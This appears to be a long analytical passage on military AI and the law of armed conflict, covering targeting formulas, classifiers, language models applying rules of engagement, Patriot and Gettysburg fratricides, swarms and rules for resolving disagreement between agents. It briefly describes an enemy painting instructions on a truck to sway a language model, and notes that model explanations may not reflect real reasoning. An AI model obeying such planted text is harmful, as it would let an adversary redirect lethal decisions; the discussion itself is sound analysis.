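These scores measure how well something fits a description, not how likely it is. In winter, a user is more likely to be wearing socks than a sundress, but the socks do less to make her dressed. The difference also matters for targeting. A lorry known to carry half ammunition and half flour partly fits a description such as "ammunition lorry". If a lorry is equally likely to be carrying ammunition or flour, there is doubt about what it is, and LOAC has separate rules for doubt. A program that recorded 0.5 for both lorries would lose this distinction.

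An engineer could score signs of hostile intent in the same way, giving perhaps 0.5 for pointing a launcher at the camp and 0.2 for ignoring a warning, and permit force when the total reaches 0.7. This would make the rule precise and open to inspection, but the numbers could still be wrong. The user of the care robot can choose her own threshold because the curtains protect her own privacy, but the people on the bridge have no say in the threshold that applies to them.

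### Three formulas for Article 57

*Designing International Humanitarian Law into military autonomous devices* (Kwik, Zurek and van Engers, 2022) outlines a targeting program that would apply the main legal tests itself. The program lists possible decisions, each combining a target, a weapon and a way of using it. It predicts the results of each decision and their probabilities, and scores the decision for expected civilian harm and military advantage. Explicit formulas then test the scores against Article 57 of Additional Protocol I. Neural networks may do the predicting and scoring, but people can still inspect the legal tests.

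Article 57(3) covers a choice between military objectives that offer a similar military advantage. The attacker must select the one whose attack is likely to endanger civilians least. For two targets, x and y, the first formula reads:

*If the advantages of x and y are similar and x causes less harm, select x; otherwise select y.*

This works when the advantages are similar. If they differ, Article 57(3) doesn't apply, but the word "otherwise" still makes the program rank the targets. Suppose x is a fuel depot with an advantage of 8 and a harm of 1, and y is a radio station with an advantage of 3 and a harm of 6. The advantages are not similar, so the program selects the radio station, which is worse on both counts. If the programmer swaps the labels, it selects the depot. An easy fix is to have the program rule out the more harmful of two targets with similar advantages and otherwise leave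 both available.

Somebody would still have to define "similar". If it means within one point, a target worth 10 is similar to one worth 9, which is similar to one worth 8. A chain of such comparisons could lead the program to a target that is not similar to the one it started with.

The second formula deals with proportionality. A decision is legal if

*expected harm ÷ anticipated advantage ≤ p*

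and illegal if the result is higher. The letter p stands for the point at which harm becomes excessive. Kwik and colleagues give it no value, and the law supplies neither a value for p nor a unit for advantage. If the developers score advantage out of 100 instead of out of 10, every ratio falls to a tenth of its former value, and p has to fall with it. So p means nothing until someone has chosen a scale, and whoever then chooses p decides what "excessive" means. Going by their median answers about the same headquarters, the academics in the experiment described earlier would have set p two and a half times as high as the officers.

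A fixed p also builds in two assumptions that are not in the treaty. The first is that twice the advantage always justifies twice the harm. The second is that a one-in-a-hundred chance of killing 100 civilians counts the same as one certain death, because the program multiplies outcomes by their probabilities. A commander might accept both assumptions but, in this design, may never learn of them.

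The third formula is for the duty to take all feasible precautions, in choosing weapons and methods, to avoid or at least minimise civilian harm. It tells the program to select the decision with the lowest ratio of harm to advantage. When two weapons offer the same advantage, this correctly favours the less harmful one. The results are more questionable when the advantages differ:

| Option | Harm | Advantage | Ratio | Ratio if the advantage scale starts at 1, not 0 |
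|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large munition | 4 | 10 | 0.40 | 0.36 |
| Small munition | 1 | 2 | 0.50 | 0.33 |

The program selects the large munition, which harms more people. But if the people who scored the advantages had started their scale at 1, the scores would be 11 and 3, as the last column shows, and the program would select the small munition.

Whether the law permits the large munition depends on the word "feasible". Because feasibility includes military considerations, Kwik and colleagues infer that commanders may reject a measure that sacrifices too much military advantage. Here, using the small munition would sacrifice four fifths of that advantage. If it would only damage the truck's cab and leave the rockets usable, a commander has a good argument that it is not a feasible alternative. That argument is much weaker if the small munition would delay the rockets until the minibus had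 gone, even though the ratio is the same.

"Feasible" may therefore permit the large munition, but it does not require it. A program that follows the formula lacks a commander's freedom to accept a smaller advantage in order to spare civilians. The formula also gives odd results when expected harm is close to zero. An option with no expected harm and an advantage of 0.1 has a ratio of zero, so it beats an option with a harm of 0.01 and an advantage of 10. The program would give up 9.9 units of advantage to avoid 0.01 units of expected harm, although in the first example it accepted three extra units of harm for eight more of advantage.

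A better test would rule out an option only if another offered at least as much advantage with less harm. It would rule out neither munition in the table, so the program would present both and leave the choice to a person. This would also fix a flaw in the overall design. The program is supposed to take the decisions that pass every test and rank them by advantage, but the third formula lets through at most one, which leaves nothing to rank.

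Kwik and colleagues called their work exploratory and left the technical details and verification for later. It is useful for showing where the law's open questions enter a program. They enter partly through the scores, which a model would learn from numbers assigned by human annotators. An inspector could confirm that 0.38 is less than 0.40 and still not know why the advantage was scored 10.

### Learned classifiers

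Nobody can write a complete rule for what a tank looks like from above in the rain, so developers show a program many labelled pictures and let it learn to tell tanks from other things. Nathan Wood, in *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2026), argues that much of distinction in wars between regular armies is object recognition of this kind. Tanks, fighter aircraft and uniforms have recognisable features, and so do some gestures of surrender, such as raised hands. The ICRC is less confident about gestures, because a soldier laying down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to shoulder it.

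Wood accepts that irregular fighters are harder to recognise. He suggests that a weapon could hold fire until someone visibly uses arms in a way that makes them a lawful target. A program that cautious would miss a lookout who directs mortar fire by telephone, treating them as a civilian. The ICRC's truck example is a more serious difficulty, because the military and civilian vehicles may look identical.

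Training also needs correct labels. Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who asks how a system can learn the principles of LOAC from precise labels that "almost cannot exist by design". An annotator can label a picture "six-wheeled flatbed truck" without knowing any law, but to label it "lawful target" they must judge what the truck was doing that day and what destroying it would have achieved. If the pictures came from strikes in one campaign, the classifier might also learn that campaign's ROE, and nobody could remove those rules by deleting a line of code.

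The ICRC goes further, regarding a weapon as indiscriminate by nature if its user cannot understand, predict or explain its output. It compares using such a weapon to firing blind. It is especially worried about systems that keep learning after activation and swarms whose members interact in unexpected ways. Wood would ask only whether a system is predictable enough for the particular mission. His test seems more workable for a fixed classifier that has been tested in similar conditions. It offers little assurance about a system that changes during the attack, because the test results describe an earlier version.

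### Language models that read the rules

A language model, the kind of program behind chatbots, can take the ROE as written, so nobody has to turn "hostile intent" into a score or foresee that tubes on a bridge might be scaffolding. If headquarters changes the rules overnight, staff can give the model the new text in the morning. The model can also use facts that no programmer thought to list, such as a minibus driver sounding his horn and waving at the truck to move. It can write out reasons for its answer, which a classifier's score does not include.

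The reasons a language model gives for an answer may not be what produced it. The model generates an explanation as it generates any other text, and the explanation can be persuasive while omitting the factor that decided the answer. Small changes in the wording of the rules or the description of the scene can also change the answer, so a lawyer who has approved the text of the ROE has not approved any particular reading of it. If the model reads writing in camera images, the enemy could even try to influence it by painting instructions on a truck.

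The model may also have to choose between readings that lawyers dispute. Suppose it has to decide whether a lorry carrying oil for export is a military objective, and the ROE do not cover the question. It was probably trained on texts on both sides of the dispute, and its answer may depend on which of those texts the description of the lorry most resembles. A legal adviser would know that the point was disputed and could ask headquarters which view the government takes. Developers can instruct a model to ask too, but this works only if the model detects the dispute.

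A more cautious arrangement would use the language model before the mission to draft formal rules from the ROE. Lawyers could then test the draft on invented cases, including the truck with its rear wheels on the approach road, and the weapon would carry only the rules they had checked. This would give up much of the flexibility that makes language models attractive, but people would have time to correct the model's interpretation.

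### Whether a machine may make the legal assessment

The ICRC objects to delegating legal assessments to machines, and would still object if these methods worked well. It argues that states and armed groups are abstract entities, which can apply the law only through people. It cites Article 57, which addresses some duties to "those who plan or decide upon an attack". As evidence of political support, it notes that the Geneva experts agreed in 2019 that human judgement was essential for complying with LOAC, and that 70 states called in 2022 for appropriate human control and judgement.

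Jensen finds no requirement of human judgement in any clause of Article 57. On his reading, it prescribes an analysis without specifying who or what must carry it out. He notes that when delegates discussed "those who plan or decide" in the 1970s, they worried about placing too heavy a burden on junior officers. For proportionality, he relies on the legal scholar Masahiro Kurosaki, who argues that the reasonable commander standard grew out of history and could be adapted for machines. The United States has taken a similar position. In 2019 Paul Ney, then general counsel of the Department of Defense, said that human control could help implement the law but should not be "an end in itself".

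The text supports Jensen on this narrow point. The phrase about those who plan or decide identifies who has the duty, and people can carry out a duty with the help of a machine, as staff already do when they use software to estimate blast damage. But Jensen also accepts that a state may use such a weapon only if it can apply the rules adequately, and that it is unclear what technology will allow. He prefers a standard of the "best application possible" of the law, whether by a human or a machine. A test could often show which is better at distinction, but a test of proportionality would first need an agreed answer about what is excessive.

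Jensen also borrows an example from Merel Ekelhof. An F-16 pilot flies to a target in bad weather, cannot see it, and releases a bomb when the aircraft's computer indicates the right moment. The pilot has neither gathered the intelligence nor done the legal analysis, and has to trust the people and systems that did. Ekelhof concludes that control over an attack is already spread across an organisation. The example weakens the idea that the person who releases the weapon must make the whole judgement. It offers less support for a weapon that searches for its own targets, because a team with a lawyer had reviewed the pilot's particular target.

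Wood thinks that critics misread the principle of distinction. He argues that it binds attackers and governs attacks, and that rifles and bombs cannot tell a soldier from a civilian either. He imagines an enemy command centre in a city, with five to ten civilians among the staff, and assumes that up to 20 civilian deaths would be proportionate. A bomb would kill everyone inside. A small armed drone would kill the soldiers and three to five civilians, because it sometimes mistakes a mop for a rifle or a telephone receiver for a pistol. Wood concludes that the attacker may use the drone, and must use it if the bomb is the only alternative.

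A critic could reply that the bomb kills civilians incidentally, while the drone selects and shoots them. Wood answers that in both cases the officer directs the attack at the command centre, and that the drone has no intentions of its own. Whether this answer holds depends on what counts as one attack. If the whole operation against the building is one attack, the cleaner's death is incidental harm. The ICRC counts each time the weapon selects and engages a particular person or object as an attack. On that view, the drone has attacked a cleaner, and the officer expected an attack like this.

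Wood's arithmetic is hard to dismiss if the only choice is between the drone and the bomb, because more people would die if the drone were banned. But his own description suggests that an officer could set the drone to engage only people in combat dress. The drone recognises combat dress with high reliability but weapons with only medium reliability, and its mistakes come from recognising weapons. The restriction would therefore probably spare most of the cleaners and secretaries. An attacker would have to consider whether this precaution was feasible before claiming that the law requires using the drone.

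### Rules of engagement for military AI

States disagree about delegation, but each can decide what its own forces may leave to a machine. In *Rules of Engagement as a Regulatory Framework for Military Artificial Intelligence* (Lieber Institute, 2024), Tobias Vestner of the Geneva Centre for Security Policy proposes that states do this through rules of engagement (ROE). He argues that ROE suit the purpose because staff can write them for a specific type of system or mission, and commanders can change them as events develop.

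Such rules could specify where and for which tasks operators may use a system, and set time checks. They could specify whether a person controls it directly, shares control or only supervises, and when the system must alert the operator to something unexpected. They could also require the operator to refer certain decisions to superiors or consult a lawyer, and call for a new legal review if the software develops new features. Vestner considers this particularly useful in situations for which nobody has tested the system or trained its operators.

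At the bridge, the ROE might let operators activate the munitions only in daylight and for thirty minutes at a time. They might also require a person to watch the video throughout, and the system to break off the attack if another vehicle came within 50 metres of the truck. Much of this repeats the limits on place and time, but a commander can adjust these rules without a new treaty or new software. The machine must, however, carry out the instruction about other vehicles by itself.

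The Asser Institute's *Controlling Military Artificial Intelligence Harnessing Rules of Engagement and Military Directives* (2025) reports on a November 2024 workshop in The Hague, where experts in law, military affairs and technology examined the idea. According to the institute's *Can Rules of Engagement and military directives effectively control military AI?*, they concluded that controls must suit the context, and that forces also need risk assessments, clear instructions and continuing training for operators. The emphasis on training is sensible, because an operator who does not know the system's usual errors cannot tell when to intervene.

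ROE have two weaknesses as a way of regulating AI. Most are secret, so outsiders could not check whether a government had set strict conditions or almost none. They can also differ between countries. If two allies sent autonomous weapons into the same valley, one country's ROE might require its weapons to break off when the minibus arrived, while the other's might let them continue.

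## How agents in one system reach conflicting judgements

Suppose the system at the bridge contains several agents, each of which either clears the truck or does not. They can disagree for reasons ranging from a dirty lens to a disputed treaty article. To sort these disagreements, an engineer can ask whether the agents would agree if they all had the same complete and accurate information about the scene. If so, their conflict was about facts, and better sensors or communications should help. Otherwise, the cause lies in the rules or in the way the software works, and more data will not remove the disagreement.

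### Sensors, old pictures and starting assumptions

At minute 4, when two people unload long tubes, a camera agent has an image consistent with rockets. A radio agent has detected no military transmissions from the truck, which is more consistent with a road crew. Each agent has correctly handled what its sensor can detect, and a closer picture of the tubes would probably resolve the disagreement.

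Agents with identical sensors can disagree if one has an older picture. When the minibus arrives at minute 9, an agent last updated at minute 8 still has the road beside the truck as empty. Military networks produce such gaps even when they are working normally. *Overcoming Joint Interoperability Challenges* (Bass, Bartels and colleagues, 2014) describes how Link 16, a data link that American and some allied forces use, gives each participant programmed time slots according to its task. On the older Link 11, a control station calls the participants in turn, and a unit that fails to answer slows the cycle for the rest. Some platforms translate Link 16 messages for units that have only the older link, but this loses some data because the older format holds less. A truck travelling at 60 kilometres an hour covers about 170 metres in ten seconds, so a short delay can put it on the bridge in one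 agent's picture and beyond it in another's.

Agents may also share every observation and still calculate different probabilities, because they started from different assumptions. Suppose one agent uses records for the whole province, where 30 percent of trucks of this type turned out to carry rockets. It starts with a probability, or prior, of 0.3. Another agent uses only the records for the valley road and starts with 0.4. Both then detect the tubes, and both treat this evidence as 20 times likelier if the truck is hostile than if it belongs to builders. Bayes' rule, the standard method of updating a probability, multiplies the odds by 20:

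- With a prior of 0.3, the odds rise from 0.43 to 8.57, which is a probability of 0.896.
- With a prior of 0.4, the odds rise from 0.67 to 13.33, which is a probability of 0.930.

If the system requires a probability of 0.9 to clear a target, the second agent clears the truck and the first does not. One more independent sign, even if only twice as likely from a rocket truck as from a builders' truck, would raise their probabilities to 0.945 and 0.964, so both would clear it. It is harder to say which prior was better, since the provincial records cover more trucks but those in the valley records are more relevant.

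Agents that exchange conclusions without the evidence behind them can make matters worse by counting the same evidence twice. Suppose the first agent reports "probably a rocket truck" because of the same tubes that the second agent has already taken into account. The second agent treats the report as new evidence, again 20 times more likely if the truck is hostile. Its probability that the truck is hostile rises from 0.930 to 0.996, although no sensor has detected anything new.

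### Thresholds and readings of a rule

Two agents may both calculate a 0.92 probability that a truck is a military objective and still disagree about it, because one requires 0.9 and the other 0.95. The law of armed conflict sets neither threshold, so someone chose each one, either as an interpretation of the law or as a matter of policy. More data might raise the probability above 0.95 and produce agreement about this truck, but the thresholds would still differ, and the agents would disagree again about the next truck at 0.92.

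The proportionality formula divides expected harm by military advantage and compares the result with a limit. Its result can hide whether two agents disagree about facts or about law. With an advantage of 7 and a limit of 0.5, an expected harm of 3 passes (3 ÷ 7 = 0.43) and an expected harm of 4 fails (4 ÷ 7 = 0.57). If one agent has counted three people in the minibus and another has counted four, a clearer image can settle the disagreement. But two agents that both expect a harm of 3 will also reach different judgements if one uses a limit of 0.5 and the other uses 0.4. The same happens under a shared limit of 0.5 if one scores the advantage at 7 and the other at 5, which may reflect different information about the rockets or a different view of what destroying them is worth. An officer who receives only "permitted" and "forbidden" cannot tell whether to seek better images or legal advice.

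Words in the ROE can cause the same conflict even when they include no explicit numbers. Suppose every agent has established that the tubes are rockets, that the two people have nothing to fire them from, and that a launcher is 20 minutes away. One agent's software treats an attack as imminent if it could begin within ten minutes, while another's uses an hour. The second agent therefore finds hostile intent and the first does not, and sensor data cannot settle which meaning of "imminent" is right. This could easily happen if two contractors separately turned the same ROE into software, each without realising they had chosen a definition.

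A language model's interpretation of a rule is not written down as a number that can be compared with another model's. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) proposes a way to measure how such models differ as decision-makers in simulated conflicts. Its measures include how often a model chooses to strike purely civilian targets and how often it chooses dual-use infrastructure, which serves both civilians and armed forces. Any strike on a purely civilian target appears to violate distinction, so a model that makes such strikes has a fault. But a model that often selects dual-use targets may be acting lawfully each time, because the lawfulness of those strikes depends on proportionality and precautions. Two models could therefore differ widely on the second measure without either having broken a rule.

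### Allies with different rules

In a coalition, agents can disagree because each has correctly applied its own country's rules. The allies agree on ROE for the operation, and governments then add restrictions, known as national caveats, for their own forces. Defense One's *Civilian Protections Are Only as Strong as the Weakest Link* (2019) traces much of this variation to politics, because a country with little at stake usually accepts less risk to its troops, its reputation and sometimes civilians. Even shared ROE leave room for differences. Fermann, in *Regulation of the Use of Force in Military Organization and Coalition Forces*, treats ROE as guidelines that people can apply only with situational judgement and local knowledge.

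Suppose one ally has a caveat forbidding attacks within 200 metres of any bridge and the other does not. If a truck is that close to a bridge, the allies' agents could share one camera and one recognition program, agree on everything about the truck, and still give opposite answers about whether they may attack it, each correct under its own ally's rules.

The law that binds the allies also differs. *The United States and (Most of) the Rest* (Articles of War, 2024), by the American law professor Michael Schmitt, describes the main differences between the United States and its partners, whose obligations are often stricter. They include disputes over civilians who join the fighting and over the enemy's war economy. Another difference, over dams, would matter a great deal to a machine. With narrow exceptions, Article 56 of Additional Protocol I forbids attacks on dams, and on military objectives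 at or near them, if the attack could release the water and cause severe civilian losses. The United States opposes this rule and relies on distinction and proportionality instead. If the truck had stopped on a dam, an ally's agent might have immediately refused to attack, while an American agent went on to weigh the harm.

Passing a target from one country's agent to another's is more complicated when the countries have different legal obligations. States that have joined the 2008 ban on cluster munitions may fight alongside the United States, which has not, but they may not expressly request cluster munitions when the choice of munition is exclusively theirs. An allied drone that sends a target to an American launcher might therefore need to record who chose the weapon. Schmitt adds that America's allies also differ among themselves. Defense One (2023), for example, describes reasonable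 disagreement among states over blockade and attacks on oil tankers.

Coalitions already have a human procedure for these conflicts. According to Utrecht University, each participating state nominates a "red card holder", who has a team of legal and intelligence experts and makes sure that the country's forces stay within their national mandate. Schmitt notes that the commander of the combined force has to adjust the operation when a partner uses its red card. A red card holder can explain the objection, but if an agent returns only "not cleared", allies can't tell whether the obstacle is a treaty, which nobody can waive for a single operation, or a caveat that a minister could lift.

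Most ROE are secret, so outsiders cannot easily tell how often different countries' rules conflict. A Canadian military lawyer told members of parliament that publishing ROE would reveal the allies' tactics to an enemy (openparliament.ca).

### The wrong truck, the order of comparison and chance

Some judgements conflict only because the agents are referring to different things. Suppose a second flatbed pulls up 15 metres behind the first, and one agent approves an attack on "the truck at the bridge" while another refuses. Both may be right, because the first agent is reporting on the front truck, which carries rockets, and the second on the truck behind, which carries scaffolding. If each sensor can misplace a vehicle by 20 metres, software that matches reports by position may easily pair reports about different trucks, or count one truck as two. More data helps only if the software attaches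 it to the right vehicle. A sharp picture of the rockets makes things worse if the software attaches it to the truck carrying scaffolding.

Identical agents with identical data can disagree if they compare their options in different orders. Suppose there are three possible attacks. Attack A has an advantage of 5 and a harm of 1, B has 6 and 2, and C has 7 and 3. The agents compare two attacks at a time, using a rule modelled loosely on Article 57(3). If the advantages are within one point of each other, they count as similar and the agent chooses the less harmful attack. Otherwise it chooses the attack with the greater advantage. An agent that compares A with B, and then the winner with C, chooses C, while an agent that compares B with C, and then the winner with A, chooses A.

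A beats B, because their advantages are similar and A does less harm. B beats C for the same reason. But the advantages of A and C are two points apart, so C beats A, and the preferences form a circle. An agent that compares two attacks and then sets the winner against the third will choose as follows:

| First comparison | Second comparison | Final choice |
|---|---|---|
| A against B: A wins | A against C: C wins | C |
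| B against C: B wins | B against A: A wins | A |
| A against C: C wins | C against B: B wins | B |

Three copies of the same program could therefore recommend three different attacks, depending only on which drone reported first. Engineers could make the copies agree by imposing one fixed order on all of them, but the engineers' choice of order would then determine which attack the copies recommend. A test that discards an option only when another offers at least as much advantage with less harm would keep all three attacks, as it kept both munitions earlier, and leave the choice to a person.

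Identical agents can also disagree by chance. A language model usually picks each word of its answer by a weighted random draw, so two copies may reach different conclusions about the same text. Developers can switch off the random draw, which makes the answer more repeatable but no more likely to be correct.

Disagreement becomes more common as a system gains agents. Suppose five independent agents each clear a given target with a probability of 0.9. The chance that all five clear it is 0.9 to the fifth power, or 0.59, and the chance that all five refuse is 0.00001, so they disagree 41 percent of the time. Two such agents disagree 18 percent of the time, and ten disagree 65 percent of the time. A designer who adds agents as a safeguard should expect more disputes even if every new agent is as reliable as the old ones.

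The calculation assumes that the agents are independent, but real agents rarely are. Five programs with the same training data and the same camera will tend to make mistakes about the same trucks. They will therefore disagree less than 41 percent of the time, and their agreement will be weaker evidence that they are right. If the five are copies of one program, their matching answers may add almost nothing to a single answer.

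### The Patriot shootings of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot air-defence batteries shot down two allied aircraft, killing three aircrew. A Patriot battery combines a radar, a computer that classifies what the radar detects, launchers and a crew. An "identification friend or foe" (IFF) system sends a coded challenge to an aircraft and waits for a coded reply.

The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US defence secretary, published a short summary of its inquiry and kept the full report classified. The board judged Patriot a substantial success at missile defence, its main task. Crews engaged all nine Iraqi ballistic missiles that threatened areas they had to defend, and none did any damage. Hawley (2007), in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*, counts 11 engagements by American units, two of which (18 percent) were shootings of allied aircraft.

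| | British Tornado, 22 March | US Navy F/A-18, 2 April |
|---|---|---|
| Radar and computer | An anti-radiation missile flying at the battery | A ballistic missile |
| IFF | No reply to the encrypted challenge; the battery had no codes for the unencrypted one | Missing from the published accounts |
| Other units | Contact only by radio relay through another battery | A second battery and the command centre also reported a missile |
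| People | The crew fired in self-defence | The command centre gave the order that led to the launch |

The Tornado had just begun its descent towards its base, and its flight path fitted the computer's description of an anti-radiation missile. These missiles home in on radars, so the battery's crew had reason to think that they were the target, and they had about a minute to decide whether to fire. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the aircraft's IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that gave no warning in the cockpit. The crew also lacked the wider picture of the airspace because the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States. If the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

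Both countries' investigators found that the crew had obeyed the ROE. In the American account, *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense' (2004)*, Central Command attributed the misidentification to the failed transponder. The British board criticised the ROE as too weak to prevent such a mistake, along with the crew's training, the aircraft's route, the missing codes and the computer's criteria. Those criteria covered anti-radiation missiles from all over the world, although the known Iraqi threat was much narrower. The British account seems more complete, because a failed transponder explains why the aircraft didn't reply but not why a descending bomber fitted the profile of a missile.

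The second case involved several linked units. The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004) reports that, according to Central Command's summary, one battery mistook the F/A-18 for a missile and told the command centre, which entered the track as a missile. Seconds later a second battery made the same mistake and concluded that the missile was heading for it. The matching reports made everyone "increasingly confident that they were all detecting the same hostile missile", and the centre ordered two launches.

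Hawley, a psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who studied the shootings for the army, gives a different account of the track and the order in *Patriot Wars* (2017). He says there was no incoming missile and that radar interference produced the track on the screens. After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had told batteries to keep their launchers on standby so that somebody could take a second look before firing. On 2 April the officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to "ready", intending them to prepare to fire. The batteries were in automatic mode, so carrying out the order launched a missile. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor was searching for a target that did not exist, and it found the F/A-18.

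If Hawley is right, the software did not do what the officer meant by his order. The weapon also hit a different object from the one on the screens, so this was partly a case of confusion over which object was meant. Hawley wrote long after the event, but he and his colleagues had read documents from the official inquiries, and his version explains how operators could mistake a plane for a much faster missile, which Central Command did not explain. An account in the AI Incident Database supports his claim about false tracks. In it, a witness describes operators staring at their screens in a command post when a technician from Raytheon, Patriot's manufacturer, ran in and told them not to shoot.

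The Defense Science Board blamed three things in particular. The encrypted IFF performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises. Patriot, the AWACS radar aircraft and the navy's Aegis ships could not reliably match their tracks, so a battery could be "very much alone". And Patriot's largely automatic operation suited heavy missile attacks rather than a sky full of friendly aircraft. Hawley adds that earlier tests had exposed the computer's misclassifications, but that the crews' training did not reflect this. The army had taught them to react quickly and trust the system.

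The board's figures also show that this trust was badly suited to the circumstances. Coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties while nine ballistic missiles threatened the defended areas, which the board rounds to 4,000 friendly flights for every enemy missile. If that ratio is used as a crude prior, evidence that is 20 times more likely if the object is a missile than if it is an aircraft would raise the chance of a missile to only about half a percent. Raising it to 90% would take evidence about 36,000 times more likely. Radars can exclude most aircraft by their speed and course, so the true prior was less extreme, but a crew that trained mainly on missile attacks would still have started with far too high an estimate of the chance of a missile.

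Neither shooting mainly involved a conflict between machines. For the Tornado, the radar's classification and the silent IFF supported the same wrong conclusion, and the second set of codes and the wider air picture, which might have contradicted them, were missing. For the F/A-18, two batteries and a command centre agreed, and their agreement increased the danger. Suppose each battery had a one percent chance of showing a false missile at a given moment. If their faults were independent, both would show one at the same moment only once in 10,000 moments, but a single source of interference affecting both could make this happen almost once in a hundred. The operators seem to have treated the second report as independent confirmation without knowing whether it was.

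A later shooting came closer to a real conflict of judgement within one network. On the night of 21–22 December 2024, the American cruiser *Gettysburg* fired at two Super Hornets returning to their carrier in the Red Sea, destroying one and narrowly missing the other. Marine Corps Times' *Five minutes of chaos* (2025) reports that the cruiser had identified a jet as an anti-ship cruise missile, while a military lawyer elsewhere in the group saw "blue tracks", the symbol for friendly forces, on the supposed missile. The lawyer noticed this at 11:25 p.m., the minute the firing began. The officer on watch gave no order to stop for almost five minutes afterwards.

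TWZ's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* lists technical causes consistent with the ships' systems having different pictures of the airspace. The cruiser's Link 16 connection had failed repeatedly, and its IFF returns did not always match the tracks it shared with other ships. The U.S. Navy found the IFF problem on other ships too. But its investigators judged that the captain's decision to fire was wrong on the information available to him, and the Navy blamed poor joint training and a lack of "forceful backup" from the crew. The systems apparently produced conflicting information, and people failed to notice or act on it in time.

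Shootings of this kind have continued. Toropin (2026), in *U.S. military explains cause of F16 crash over the Middle East*, reports that Kuwaiti air defences shot down three American F-15Es in March 2026, and that an American F-16 went down on 4 December after another American aircraft targeted it by mistake. The inquiry into the F-16 crash is still under way.

### Swarms

A swarm is a group of robots that coordinate among themselves while a person directs the group rather than each member. In *Swarm Robotics*, written for the UN's disarmament research institute, Ekelhof and Persi Paoli (2020) explain that orders may go to one central robot, several squad leaders or all members. The robots then divide the work by following a leader, voting or bidding for tasks. Each member acts on simple rules and on what it can detect nearby. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli found no general method that explains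 how these rules produce the group's behaviour, so an engineer could check every member's rules and still not know what the swarm would do.

Suppose 20 munitions are searching the valley when the minibus arrives, and a ridge cuts the radio link between 12 in the north and eight in the south. The northern group detects the minibus and refuses to attack. Trees block the southern group's view of the road, so it still has the picture from minute 8 and clears the truck for attack. The agents within each group agree. A southern munition might therefore strike with the support of every member it can reach, although most of the swarm has information that counts against the attack.

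A weak link can have much the same effect as a broken one. If a warning about the minibus has to pass through five relays, each with a 0.9 probability of passing it on, it reaches the far end only 59 percent of the time unless the swarm repeats it. The designers also have to decide how the swarm should treat silence, because a member that receives nothing from the north cannot tell whether the northern group has nothing to report, has lost its radios or no longer exists. If the swarm treats silence as consent, jamming makes attacks more likely, but if it treats silence as refusal, an enemy can stop it with a jammer.

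The swarm does not regain a shared picture as soon as the link is restored. The two groups may have recorded the truck at slightly different positions, so the merged picture may show two trucks instead of one, and the swarm may send a munition after each. Time stamps help to identify the older record if the clocks agree. But the newest record isn't always the best, since a blurred image from minute 10 may show less than a clear one from minute 9.

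Swarm designers accept some of these problems in exchange for resilience. *The more-than-human biopolitics of swarming* (Hälterlein, 2025) describes why a group that can lose any member and keep working with little communication appeals to militaries. The same features allow part of a swarm to keep acting on outdated information. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, lists cooperation between weapons among the trends that make it harder for users to understand what might trigger an attack. PAX campaigns for a treaty, but its concern follows from how swarms work, because the trigger may be a message from another machine that the user cannot see.

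Whether a swarm carries out one attack or many also affects which rules apply. Pollard argues in *Regulating armed swarms under international law* that a swarm can count as a "bombardment" under Article 51 of the Protocol, judged from the moment a commander authorises its deployment. On that reading, many deployments would be unlawful whatever the individual members later decided.

Little is public about how armed swarms work in the field. Ekelhof and Persi Paoli wrote in 2020 that robotic swarms were not yet operational, and Pollard wrote in 2024 that armed swarms were still in their infancy. By 2021 at least eleven states had announced military research programmes on swarms, according to Hälterlein, who relied on public documents such as strategy papers, manufacturers' statements and press reports. The US Air Force had announced one such project, for small loitering munitions, as early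 as 1998 and ended it after a few years and several test flights. The demonstrations that Ekelhof and Persi Paoli describe involve narrow tasks such as flying in formation, mapping an area or patrolling a perimeter, which a swarm can do well without having to reconcile conflicting reports about the same vehicle.

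## Settling a conflict between agents

When the agents in a system disagree about a target, the combination rule determines whether the system fires or holds fire. Designers choose the rule before the mission, usually without knowing what the agents will disagree about, and their choice largely determines who suffers when the agents are wrong.

### Seven combination rules

| Rule | When the system attacks | Who mainly bears the cost of error |
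|---|---|---|
| Any agent may act | At least one agent clears the target | Civilians, because one agent's mistake is enough |
| One designated agent decides | That agent clears it | Whoever that agent is worst at recognising |
| Majority | More than half the agents clear it | People whom only a minority of agents have detected |
| Unanimity with a veto | Every agent clears it | The attacker's own troops, and civilians whom the spared enemy goes on to attack |
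| Weighted scores | The agents' weighted average reaches a threshold | People whom only a low-weighted agent has detected |
| Debate | The agents agree, or vote, after exchanging arguments | Civilians if a bad argument for attacking spreads, troops if time runs out |
| Referral to a person | The person approves | Troops while the person decides, civilians if the person merely accepts the machine's view |

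Suppose the camera agent refuses to attack at minute 9 of the bridge case because it has detected the minibus. The radio and records agents cannot detect the minibus and still approve the attack on the truck. The system attacks if the rule requires approval from any one agent or from a majority, and holds fire if the rule requires approval from all of them. If one designated agent decides, the passengers' lives depend on whether the designers chose the camera agent.

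The best rule depends on the mission. Letting any single agent fire is defensible on a ship far from land with a missile approaching, since there are few civilians to hit and failing to stop the missile may kill the crew. The same rule would be reckless over a valley road, where civilians may be present. Designers can also use one rule for starting an attack and another for stopping it. For example, a system might need a majority to launch a munition but let any single agent call it off, so that continuing the attack requires unanimity. This suits the duty to cancel an attack that turns out to be unlawful.

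### Independent agents and shared faults

Suppose three independent agents each wrongly clear 2 percent of protected objects and rightly clear 90 percent of lawful targets. A majority wrongly clears a protected object if exactly two or all three agents err, which has a probability of 3 × 0.02² × 0.98 + 0.02³, or about 0.12 percent. The last column of the table adds a fault that misleads all three agents at once for 1 percent of protected objects.

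| Rule | Right clearances | Wrong clearances, independent agents | Wrong clearances with the shared fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any agent may act | 99.9% | 5.9% | 6.8% |
| One designated agent | 90% | 2% | 3.0% |
| Majority | 97.2% | 0.12% | 1.12% |
| Unanimity | 72.9% | 0.0008% | 1.0008% |

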